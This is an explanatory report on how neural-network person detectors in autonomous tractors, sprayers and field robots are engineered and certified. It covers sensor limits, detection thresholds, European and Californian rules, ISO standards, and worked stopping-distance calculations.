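# Certifying neural-network person detection in autonomous field machinery

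## Autonomous field machines and how they detect people

An autonomous field machine is a tractor, self-propelled implement or robot that works in a field, orchard or polytunnel with no operator on board. It follows a planned path by satellite positioning. Tractors have steered themselves this way for some twenty years, but with a driver in the cab who, among other jobs, watched for people. On a driverless machine, a person detector does this instead. It consists of sensors and a trained neural network, and it reports whether somebody is there and where. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted on example images. To certify the machine, somebody has to show that the detector works well enough.

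Certification, conformity assessment and safety case are easily confused terms used in showing that a machine is safe. In certification, an independent body checks a product or its development process against a written standard and issues a certificate. The certificate covers what the body examined, which may be a single sensor. Conformity assessment is the legal procedure by which a manufacturer or an independent body establishes that a product meets the rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A machine can have any one of these without the others. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, lists a product called AgriRobot as a "certified safety system" for driverless farm machinery and adds that its makers developed it according to three international standards. A buyer would still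 have to ask what the certificate covers, because a company can follow a standard without having the result certified.

### The machines and the people around them

Much of the autonomous equipment farmers can buy today comes as a kit for an ordinary tractor. In February 2025, John Deere (2025) announced a set of 16 cameras for the cab roof of its 8R and 9R tractors that lets them till a field with nobody in the seat. AGCO, the American group behind Fendt tractors, sells a competing kit called OutRun. OutRun first automated tractors that pull a grain cart alongside a combine harvester, and *OutRun tillage automation system released* (Garvey, 2026) reported that a tillage version was coming onto the market for Fendt's 900 series. A manager at the company had earlier put the hardware at $50,000 to $60,000, plus $15,000 a year. Farmers are also starting to use kits for planting. The retrofit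 firm Sabanto extended its planting system to more equipment in November 2026, according to *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (High Plains Journal, 2026), and *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) profiled a Kentucky farmer who now plants his 2,000 acres of row crops with a driverless kit.

Other companies design the whole machine to work without a driver. The Dutch firm AgXeed makes a tracked machine that has 230 horsepower and weighs just over 8 tons (World Agritech, *AgBot T2 7 high HP field robot*, 2025). GUSS, a Californian maker of driverless orchard sprayers, had more than 250 in service by the time John Deere bought the company in August 2025 (John Deere, 2025). Kubota and the software firm Agtonomy were still piloting their orchard tractor in October 2026 (Martin, *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*, 2026). In March,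 the machinery magazine profi (2026) reported that Agrointelli, the Danish maker of the Robotti field robot, had gone bankrupt.

The positioning company Hexagon expects mostly hybrid tractors for the next few years, which the farmer drives to the field and then switches to autonomous operation, according to FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026). This puts a person on foot beside the machine at the start of every job. With Deere's system, as described in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Deere Advances In-Field Autonomy*, the farmer selects the field boundary on a screen in the cab, steps out and starts the work from a phone. The tractor scans for obstacles before it moves, according to John Deere's product page.

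The same farmer may come back later to drag a fallen branch out of the way. A combine driver and a truck driver work around a grain cart, and either may climb down. Orchards have pickers and pruners. Other people may enter the field unexpectedly, including walkers, a neighbour looking for a dog, and children, since a farm is often a family's home. They have had no training and wear no bright vests, and a small child is shorter than many crops.

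Autonomous field machines often work with nobody watching. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), Deere manager Michael Porter explained that a farmer can start the tractor, go home and sleep through the night. He also argued that 16 cameras pick up a lot more than two eyes. More cameras remove blind spots, but the number of cameras does not indicate how often the software overlooks a person.

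Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, worked out how reliable the protection on a large orchard robot would have to be. The risk assessment gave a required performance level of d or e, the two most demanding on a scale from a to e, depending on how much the robot would interact with untrained people.

### From image to stop

Engineers call the chain from sensor to brakes the obstacle protective system, a term from ISO 18497, the international safety standard for automated farm machinery. Its sensors can include stereo cameras, which derive distance from the shift between two overlapping images; lidar, which times the return of laser pulses; radar, which does something similar with radio waves; and thermal cameras, which register heat.

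Reina, Milella and colleagues compared four types of sensor on farm vehicles in *Ambient Awareness for Agricultural Robotic Vehicles* (2016). Stereo cameras gave rich detail out to 15 to 30 m but did badly in fog, smoke or poor light. Lidar measured distance accurately to 30 or 40 m, but dust and rain disturbed it. Radar worked through dust and reached 100 m or more, but its coarse resolution made it hard to tell what an object was. Thermal cameras detected people and animals in the dark, but had relatively low resolution and were awkward to calibrate. Reina and colleagues concluded that no single sensor is reliable in every situation. Their range figures are ten years old and sensors have improved since, but dust still blocks light. Deere nevertheless relies on cameras alone to detect obstacles during tillage. It has added lidar to an orchard tractor to help it navigate under trees that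 block satellite signals, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025).

Next the image goes to the network. In Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), for example, a Deere engineer described the system on the company's first driverless tractor. Six pairs of cameras delivered three frames a second. A network with 10 million parameters used the colour and distance of each pixel to assign it to one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects (such as vehicles, animals and rocks), and the tractor's own implement. There was no separate class for people, so a person was presumably classified as a large object. The tractor stopped for any unknown object within about 10 m.

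A network of this kind produces a confidence score for each class, usually between 0 and 1. The designers choose a threshold, and a score above it counts as a detection. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked that results with that score are right about nine times in ten.

The choice of threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. A miss is an encounter (one occasion on which a person is in the machine's path, or enters it) in which the system fails to detect the person in time to prevent contact. A false stop is a stop with no person or real obstacle in the way. Take an invented tractor that tills at 10 km/h, with invented figures:

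| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 encounters | False stops per 100 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents four misses but adds 45 false stops. The next step down prevents only one more miss and adds 340 false stops. At that setting the tractor stops unnecessarily four times an hour, which gives its owner a good reason to switch the system off. No threshold in the table eliminates misses, because the network's score for the last person is so close to its score for bare soil that any threshold low enough to detect them would also stop the tractor for soil.

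Deere used remote review to shorten false stops. After its 2022 tractor stopped, several people independently reviewed the images and restarted the machine if they all agreed that nothing was there. This took about 23 seconds. At four false stops an hour, the hypothetical tractor would lose about a minute and a half, which many farmers could accept, so remote review allows a lower detection threshold. It also adds a new way to hit someone. If the detector correctly stops the tractor for a person but every reviewer overlooks that person in the images, the tractor drives on.

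After applying the threshold, the software links detections from one frame to the next and may wait for several in a row before it acts. This tracking filters out much of the flicker but delays the response. At three frames a second, waiting for three detections takes two thirds of a second, in which the invented tractor covers nearly 2 m of its 10 m. Tracking helps less against misses than it would if the frames were independent. Somebody lying in stubble looks much the same a third of a second later, so a network that misses them in the first frame will probably miss them in the next four. If the frames were independent, a network that missed a person in one frame out of ten would miss them five times in a row only once in 100,000 encounters.

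The last step is the stop command. Many designs define two zones around the machine. A person detected in the hazard zone must trigger a stop, and a person detected in the larger warning zone must trigger a warning. In DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023), a Deere project manager said the vision computer "sends a request to stop", which the tractor then carries out. Carrying out the request is ordinary machine engineering, using brakes and wiring that engineers have long known how to make dependable.

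### Broken parts, design errors and systems that are not good enough

A safety function can fail because of a hardware fault, such as a lens cracked by a stone or a connector that shakes loose. It can also fail because of a design mistake, such as a line of code that ignores the rear cameras whenever the implement is up. Functional safety, the discipline of keeping control systems from causing harm by malfunctioning, developed to address these two problems. Designers use redundant channels and self-tests to deal with hardware faults, and careful specification, review and testing to deal with design mistakes.

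A system can also fail when every part works and the code does what its programmers intended, because it isn't good enough for the situation. Safety engineers call a circumstance that exposes this kind of failure, such as low sun or dust, a triggering condition. Deere encountered a harmless one. Willy Pell, who heads Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, recalled in Vision Systems Design that at night, with the lights on, a moth would stop a 40,000-pound machine. Nobody had thought to train on insects, and the problem would have been hard to predict from the design drawings. An engineer had earlier told the same magazine that the tractor performed better in the dark because the lighting never changes, and both accounts can be true.

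One could call the moth a design error, since somebody might have thought of insects, but it needs a different remedy from a coding error. A reviewer can find a wrong line of code by comparing it with the specification, and here there was no specification. A pressure-sensitive bumper has one, which is to stop the machine above a given force. A specification for a camera would have to define what a person looks like in every light, whether standing, crouching, under a tarpaulin, half behind a wheel or carrying a ladder, and nobody can write that. Developers collect examples to use in place of a definition. Deere's developers had more than 200 million image pairs from close to 20 states.

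The result of training can't be reviewed like code either. A programmer can read the bumper's rule and see that it is right, but nobody can read 10 million weights and find the ones that detect crouching children, or notice that they are missing. Redundant channels add little protection if each runs the same network on similar images. So once the wiring and ordinary software are in good order, most of the remaining danger in a person detector probably comes from inadequate performance when nothing is faulty. This conclusion is based on how these systems are built, not on accident counts.

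Some approaches simplify the detection problem. Judging by its classes, Deere's network mostly has to recognise what is safe to drive over, so the machine can stop for anything else. Reina and colleagues saw an advantage in modelling the ground, because a system built on a list of obstacles can find only the kinds on its list. But this approach requires a definition of "ground", and a person lying in dusty clothes on dusty soil comes close to fitting it. Bell instead chose a target that is easy to specify, the strong reflection of high-visibility vests in lidar data. In tests, the detector found every wearer within 4 m and raised no false alarms. This is an impressive result for trained staff in vests at very short range, but the detector would not protect a child without one.

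### Field and road

Most work on detecting people from vehicles has come from cars, and some of its assumptions fail off the road. Reina and colleagues point out that methods which estimate a flat ground plane do not carry over to rutted soil under a crop, and that most systems for combining radar with cameras assumed flat ground and car-like obstacles. Crops can partly or fully hide people. Tillage normally raises dust, so a detector that works only in clean air is useless on a dry day. People in fields also bend, kneel and lie down, to make repairs or rest in the shade. Implements also widen the danger area. OutRun takes implements up to about 55 feet (17 m) across, so a person standing 7 m to the side of the tractor can be in the implement's path. Garvey attributes this width limit to what the cameras can see.

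Field machines move more slowly than cars, so they have more time to react. The newer Deere system detects objects up to 24 m away. A car in town at 50 km/h covers that distance in 1.7 seconds, while the invented tractor needs almost nine and an orchard sprayer at 2.5 mph needs more than twenty. Stopping is also usually safe, since a tractor standing in a field seldom endangers anyone, while a car that stops in a motorway lane may. Farmers can also restrict access to a field with gates and signs, but carmakers can't restrict access to a street. The geofence that manufacturers advertise is a virtual boundary that keeps the machine inside the field but doesn't stop people from walking in.

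Evidence about how reliably a machine detects people is also harder to collect in fields than in cities, because a car in a city meets pedestrians all day, while a tillage tractor may work for a long time without meeting anyone. Deere says its GUSS sprayers have worked autonomously for 500,000 hours, but it did not say how often a person was in a sprayer's path, so the total doesn't show how often the sprayers miss people.

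## Which laws and standards a field machine must meet

European machinery law requires manufacturers to identify hazards, reduce risks, document the work and, for some products, involve an independent body. It sets no maximum miss rate for a person detector. The main text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Papers that give 14 January have probably copied the first printing, which a corrigendum corrected within a week. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a notice from CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, there are no transitional provisions between the two laws. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market before 20 January 2027, but machines placed on the market from then on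 must meet the new rules.

### Tractors and other machines

The manufacturer must first determine whether the product is legally a tractor. The Machinery Regulation excludes farm and forestry tractors that fall under an older law, Regulation 167/2013, and equipment designed for them, but it covers machinery mounted on a tractor. Regulation 167/2013 requires type approval, in which a national authority examines a representative tractor and approves the type before the manufacturer may sell it. Many of its requirements, such as those for rollover protection and seat design, protect a driver. It defines a tractor by, among other things, at least two axles, a design speed of at least 6 km/h and pulling power as the main function. Neither a driverless orchard sprayer nor a weeding robot that travels at 3 km/h is a tractor under this definition.

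The hypothetical tractor, which tills at 10 km/h, almost certainly counts as a tractor in law. If it is an ordinary tractor with a camera kit on the roof, the kit's legal status is unclear. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as part of a product within the regulation's scope, which excludes type-approved tractors. But the kit also protects people from the implement, which the regulation does cover. A kit maker would be wise to get a written answer from an authority before choosing a certification route.

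Someone who fits a kit to a machine that the Regulation does cover, such as a sprayer, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the work is a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the original maker did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires new protective devices tied into the safety controls. People who modify their own machines are exempt only if they are non-professional users, so a farmer converting a sprayer for the farm's own work would not be exempt.

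A self-propelled machine that also uses public roads, usually to move between workplaces, comes under the European Union's (2024) separate approval rules for non-road mobile machinery.

### From risk assessment to CE mark

Under the Machinery Regulation, a driverless sprayer is autonomous mobile machinery if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work, within its area of travel and work, without an operator's permanent involvement. Such a machine must either stay in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Few growers will put light barriers around an orchard, so in practice the law requires a detector.

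The manufacturer must first assess the risks of both intended use and misuse that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A farmer walking up to a moving sprayer to look at a blocked nozzle is surely predictable. The manufacturer must then make the design safer, add protective devices, and inform users of the residual risk (the risk that remains after these measures), in that order. A warning in the manual to keep children away therefore cannot replace a detector that could have found them.

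The sprayer must also meet the essential health and safety requirements in the Regulation's Annex III. Two of these are hard for a neural network to meet. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Read literally, these requirements rule out any detector that can miss a person and let the machine drive on, including the invented tractor's detector at every threshold in its table. But where an objective cannot be met with the state of the art, Annex III requires the manufacturer only to come as close as possible. That clause probably allows an imperfect detector onto the market, though it gives no figure for how close is enough.

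The manufacturer records all this in technical documentation and keeps it for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". That definition fits the code around a neural network but hardly its weights, so an inspector would learn little about the detector from the code.

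Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and puts the CE mark on the machine. The mark alone does not show that anyone outside the company has checked the detector. If an independent body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

### When an independent body must assess the detector

Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate to assess products. They can examine a specimen of the product, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit. Whether a manufacturer needs a notified body depends on the two lists in Annex I of the Regulation.

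Products in Part A always require a notified body. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, but the notified body then assesses only the built-in system. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers of these devices may do their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request) that are specific to that category and cover every relevant requirement. If a product is in neither part, the manufacturer assesses it.

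A safety component, by definition, is something a company sells independently. A detector that the sprayer's own maker develops and builds in is therefore probably not a Part B device. So two facts settle the route, namely who sells the detector and whether its behaviour counts as self-evolving:

| | Network counts as self-evolving | Network does not count as self-evolving |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | Part A: notified body compulsory | Part B: notified body, unless specific harmonised standards cover everything |
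| Detector built in by the machine's maker | Part A: notified body compulsory, for the detector only | Probably unlisted: manufacturer's own assessment |

How the law treats a built-in detector therefore depends on what "self-evolving" means. Nearly all of these networks are frozen, meaning that the developer trains the network and fixes its weights before selling the machine, and the weights change only when the developer sends an update.

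The wording favours the view that a frozen network is not "self-evolving". If all machine learning were self-evolving, the drafters could have left the term out. Annex III also links the term to change after sale, because it requires the risk assessment to include hazards foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A recital describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions". A frozen detector does not learn in the field, so it will give the same image the same score in its fifth season as in its first.

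Others have read the phrase more broadly. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023), explained self-evolving behaviour as "machine learning", and CEMA wrote of AI modules "using learning techniques" to ensure safety functions. Both notices are short, and neither argues for this reading. The Regulation's own criteria support it better. A high-risk category belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new technology, and both are true of a frozen person detector. Annex III also prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, where the change could be hazardous. Few companies would therefore dare to sell a person detector that keeps learning at work, and if Part A covered only those detectors, it would cover almost nothing.

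The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, although the broad one fits its purpose. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading for a built-in detector avoids paying a notified body, but risks an authority later finding that every machine sold went through the wrong procedure.

### The AI Act and the change of July 2026

The same question affects which AI rules apply. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies, includes a UK government memorandum on what this means for machines. According to the memorandum, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. This includes Part B products, even though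 their makers may opt out of that assessment by following standards. Products outside Annex I are not high-risk. If a frozen, built-in detector is unlisted, as the narrow reading implies, it avoids both the notified body and the high-risk rules, although the same detector sold separately would be high-risk.

The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the threshold for now. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP seems to expect more. Its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists a vision system that detects humans as an example of a device to which both laws could have applied at once.

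The EU has since removed most of that overlap. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply through sector-specific law to those in Section B, which already included tractors under Regulation 167/2013. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements cover risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

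Until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Complying with them gives a system a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless somebody shows otherwise. This helps the manufacturer of a person detector with the paperwork on data and risk management, but a general AI standard will not specify how small a child the detector has to find, or at what distance.

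Industry argued for the change because a manufacturer might otherwise have had to assess its detector under the AI Act and then assess it again, as part of the complete machine, under machinery law. At two meetings in Belfast, businesses named the complexity of complying with both regimes as their main concern, according to the Department for the Economy. Manufacturers should now need only one set of tests and documents.

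The European Trade Union Confederation objected in Social Europe, giving the example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. It argued that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry over the safeguards, and that a standard "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take pedestrian recognition out of the high-risk category.

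Its complaint about delay is the weakest part. The 2028 deadline matches the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply to products still in Section A, so machinery has not fallen behind them. In the meantime, Annex III of the Machinery Regulation already requires machines with self-evolving systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the record serves only to demonstrate conformity to an authority that requests it, so this rule would give the forklift driver no right to see it. The duty may not apply at all if a frozen network is not self-evolving. The worry about definitions therefore deserves more attention than it gets, since "self-evolving" could already exclude the detectors that most concern the unions.

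### What ISO 18497 covers

Standards are voluntary, but following one can make it much easier for a manufacturer to show that a machine meets legal requirements. Once the *Official Journal of the European Union* cites a harmonised standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

Machine-safety standards come in three types. A type-A standard gives basic concepts that apply to all machinery. A type-B standard covers one safety aspect, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. A type-C standard gives detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, and takes precedence over the other two types where they differ. A manufacturer can work through a good type-C standard clause by clause, but if it has only type-A and type-B standards, it must decide for itself how a general principle applies to its sprayer.

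ISO 18497 is a type-B standard whose four parts, on machine design, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification, replaced a single 2018 standard in 2024. The part on obstacle protection, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), sets out design principles for obstacle protective systems. Its scope excludes more detailed requirements for design, verification and validation, as well as forestry and public roads. Its annexes on warning and hazard zones and on detection performance are "informative", so a manufacturer can comply without following them.

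The committee kept the standard general because, it explained, farm machines vary too much for requirements based only on a function's level of automation to be accurate for all of them. It chose not to use the six levels of driving automation familiar from cars, and left particular machines and uses to future type-C standards. This is sensible, since a 900-pound vineyard robot and a tractor with a 17 m implement have little in common beyond operating without a driver. But until those type-C standards exist, each manufacturer relies on its own judgement. California officials had made a similar complaint about the 2018 version, finding that it offered definitions and principles but no "prescriptive requirements or specific benchmarks" (quoted in Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

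Annex ZA of the European edition matches clauses of the standard with legal requirements in a table, which shows how far the presumption of conformity could reach. The obstacle-protection part covers the safety and reliability of control systems, failure of the power supply, warnings, and instructions. The table marks starting, stopping, moving parts, the special requirements for protective devices, and the travelling function of mobile machines as "NOT COVERED". A company that follows the whole obstacle-protection standard therefore gains no presumption from it that the machine stops as the law requires. Other standards, including other parts of ISO 18497, may deal with some of the requirements that are not covered.

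The annex also refers to the 2006 directive, which is the wrong law for anyone selling after January 2027. ISO and its European partners prepared the standard under that directive, and the annex offers a presumption of conformity only once the *Official Journal* has cited the standard under it. The standard needs a separate citation under the new Regulation 2023/1230. ISO advises users to check the *Official Journal*'s list frequently, and a manufacturer planning a 2027 launch should look for a citation under the new Regulation. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that harmonised standards addressing AI were not yet available under the Machinery Regulation.

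This matters most for the maker of a separately sold detector, who may assess it without a notified body only if specific standards cover every relevant requirement. A general standard with that many gaps could not meet this condition on its own, even if it were cited. For now, a notified body should assess such a detector, however one interprets "self-evolving".

### California and the rest of the United States

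California regulates the use of driverless tractors as well as their design. A workplace safety rule, which Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* dates to 1977, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have an operator at the controls, regardless of how well the equipment detects people. The operator may stand away from the driving position only under narrow conditions, including a maximum distance of 10 feet from the controls and a top speed of 2 mph.

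Growers and manufacturers have tried since 2019 to change section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety rules. In December 2021, the tractor maker Monarch petitioned the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes those rules, to exempt autonomous tractors from the section. The board refused, as it had refused an earlier petition, and called rulemaking premature. It asked for updates on Monarch's trial, which was running under a temporary exemption.

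In late 2024 the board ordered an advisory committee on the matter. It met three times, most recently in August 2025, and found almost no injury data, because accident reports do not distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* described the four options staff then proposed for California: allow only light, slow machines near people; require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing; approve each machine before deployment and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses; or leave the rule alone. Labour representatives pressed for better data. Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers told The Mendocino Voice that the unions wanted data from Californian workplaces, which nobody can lawfully collect under the current rule.

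Miiller has an interest in the outcome, but the problem he identified is real. Data from other states or from empty fields would help only partly, because empty fields produce no encounters with people, and encounters in a Kansas wheat field differ from those in a vineyard full of pickers. A supervised trial with an observer on an emergency stop is close to the second option, and it would collect the missing evidence without leaving the pickers to rely on an unproven detector.

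By 31 August 2026 the board had issued no notice of rulemaking, and no agenda since January had included the subject, so the operator rule is still in force. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists the committee's next meeting as undetermined. According to Agri-Pulse, Cal/OSHA, which enforces the rule, issued a memo in 2024 that allows driverless tractors where no workers are in the danger zone. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner thinks that a field without employees is outside the agency's jurisdiction, but The Mendocino Voice noted that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this. Her reading would explain how six driverless robots can treat vines near Hopland at night.

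Elsewhere in the United States, a manufacturer needs no federal approval to sell a driverless tractor. It can follow ISO 18497 voluntarily, and may face product-liability suits if someone is hurt. California's outright requirement for an operator sets it apart. But the California Farm Bureau's Bryan Little exaggerated when he told the board that such regulatory uncertainty "exists nowhere else in the world", since European law also has open questions.

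### How road vehicles reach the market

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. The EU route for unlisted machinery is similar, but many federal car standards specify a test and a pass mark, while the sprayer's manufacturer declares conformity with requirements as broad as preventing hazardous situations.

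The EU uses type approval for cars, as it does for tractors. For fully automated vehicles, rules from 2022 add to the physical tests an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, in which an authority examines how the company reached its conclusions. China added a mandatory national standard in 2026, whereas ISO 18497 is optional everywhere. Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a published specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

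California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let companies apply for permits to test and deploy heavy driverless trucks, and the Teamsters union has sued over them, as CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reported. A grower who wants a driverless tractor to work near pickers must instead seek a variance from the operator rule. Miiller doubts that the DMV's approach would suit farming, because dozens of small equipment makers could overwhelm Cal/OSHA with applications.

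## Turning the hazard into a detection requirement

Neither European law nor ISO 18497 sets a maximum miss rate for a person detector, so the manufacturer has to derive one, starting with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the type-A standard on machine design. Bell followed the usual four steps for the orchard robot: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate each risk, and evaluate whether it needs reducing.

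The limits describe the machine, its job and its surroundings in enough detail to show the hazards. Bell's description included weeds up to 0.8 m high, which could hide a toddler or a kneeling picker. For the invented tractor, the limits include a top working speed. It tilled at 10 km/h in the earlier example, but if its manufacturer allows 15 km/h for light cultivation, the detection requirement has to hold at 15 km/h.

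The main hazard is the tractor driving into someone. ISO calls propulsion a "hazardous function", meaning one that can cause harm in normal operation. The German commission for occupational safety and standardisation (KAN) wants manufacturers to assume that the public can generally walk into the danger zone (*Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery*, 2025). Detection would therefore have to cover children and people with impaired abilities as well as workers. KAN considers current assistance systems, the optional aids that help a driver notice people, insufficient for this, so a manufacturer can't simply reuse one on a driverless tractor.

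### The risk graph

If the manufacturer relies on electronics to prevent contact, ISO 25119 helps it decide how dependable they must be. In the standard's second part, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2019), engineers suppose that the safety function has malfunctioned and then grade three factors:

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E), by frequency | Controllability (C) |
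|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injury | Once in a lifetime | Operator or bystander avoids harm |
| 1 | Full recovery | Less than once a year | Over 99% avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | More than once a year | Over 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or severe disability | More than once a month | People generally cannot avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Almost every operation | – |

A chart called the risk graph converts the three grades into a required agricultural performance level (AgPL), from a to e. Higher grades lead to a more demanding level.

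The severity grade for a tractor of several tons pulling steel tines is clearly S3, but a small robot may warrant a lower one. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, Shutske accepts that contact with a 100-pound robot might not be a serious concern, but wants its maker to show this in the assessment.

Exposure is harder to grade. If the invented tractor works 500 hours a year and has one encounter per 100 hours, its five encounters a year give E2. The standard also allows grading by duration. If each encounter lasts ten seconds, people are exposed for about 0.003% of the operating time, which gives E0. Where both methods are appropriate, the higher grade applies. But the farmer who steps out of the cab and starts the job by phone is near the machine in almost every operation, which gives E4. The farmer should count, because a tractor that wrongly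 moves off can hit them before they have walked away.

Removing the driver affects controllability. If a person detector fails on a tractor with a driver, the driver may still see the person and brake. Under the earlier edition, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2010), engineers were generally supposed to take the operator's reaction into account. Without a driver, only the person in the way can prevent the accident. A child or someone asleep in the stubble can't be expected to do so, which points to C3. For the same severity and exposure, C3 requires a higher performance level than C1, so removing the driver makes the requirement stricter even though the tractor is no more dangerous mechanically.

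*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), which discusses the automotive counterpart of ISO 25119, also predicts that controllability will generally rise to C3 once the car no longer depends on its driver. ISO 25119 leaves more room for argument because it counts the bystander's ability to escape. A manufacturer could claim C2 by arguing that more than nine in ten adults would hear a tractor and step aside. That may be true of adults who are awake and facing the tractor, but a detector most needs to protect people outside that group.

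ISO 25119 does not prescribe a level for a particular application, so the manufacturer decides unless a type-C standard sets one. Bell used a different standard and arrived at d or e for the orchard robot. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016) took its levels from a standard for personal care robots and assigned e to collision avoidance. Level e is a reasonable working assumption for the invented tractor too.

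However, a performance level grades how dependably the control system performs its function, and so how well it deals with faults, rather than how often the detector misses a person. Most misses probably happen when nothing is faulty. Ingibergsson and colleagues suggested that the safety level does not directly constrain the detection algorithm, and they added checks that the camera was working. One check tested for a normal spread of brightness in the image, and another for a marker placed in view. Together they detected a fully covered lens but not a partly covered one. Even perfect checks of this kind would only establish that the camera has a clear view of the field, and the network could still miss a person in it. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate detection requirement that specifies a distance and a permitted miss rate.

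### How far ahead the detector must see

At 15 km/h the tractor travels 4.2 m every second. Suppose that 0.8 seconds pass between a person coming into view at the edge of the zone and the brakes taking hold, and that the brakes then slow the tractor by 3 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

4.2 × 0.8 + 4.2² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 6.2 m

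The stop takes about 2.2 seconds, and the person may also be walking towards the tractor during that time. ISO 13855, the standard for how far protective devices must be from a hazard, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. According to DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, the same speed applies to three-dimensional detection zones. At that speed, a person covers 3.5 m in 2.2 seconds, so the detector has to recognise them at least 9.7 m away. A system that reacts to objects within 10 m, as Deere's did in 2022, would have a margin of 30 cm.

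That margin disappears quickly. The next table keeps the speed and reaction time and changes only the braking, again with invented but plausible values:

| Condition | Deceleration (m/s²) | Tractor's stopping distance (m) | Distance the person walks (m) | Detection distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level ground | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Dry, 10% downhill slope | 2.0 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
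| Wet soil, level | 1.5 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 14.8 |
| Trailer without brakes, 1.5 times the tractor's weight | 1.2 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 17.4 |
| Wet soil and 10% downhill slope | 0.5 | 20.7 | 14.6 | 35.3 |

The required distance in the last row is much longer than the separate effects of wet soil and slope would suggest. Wet soil halves the available deceleration, and gravity takes away another 1 m/s², leaving little to stop the machine. The required 35 m exceeds the 24 m at which Deere's newer system detects objects. Slowing down is cheaper than fitting a better camera. At 10 km/h, the required distance is about 20 m on the same wet slope and only 6.3 m on dry, level ground.

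The tractor can adapt its speed only if its control system has information about the load it is pulling and the ground it is driving on. KAN applies its criteria to the combination of tractor and implement, and suggests that the tractor's safety system should prevent it from moving off if the system finds the combination unsafe. If the tractor can't measure the trailer's weight or the grip of the soil, the manufacturer has to assume the worst case it permits.

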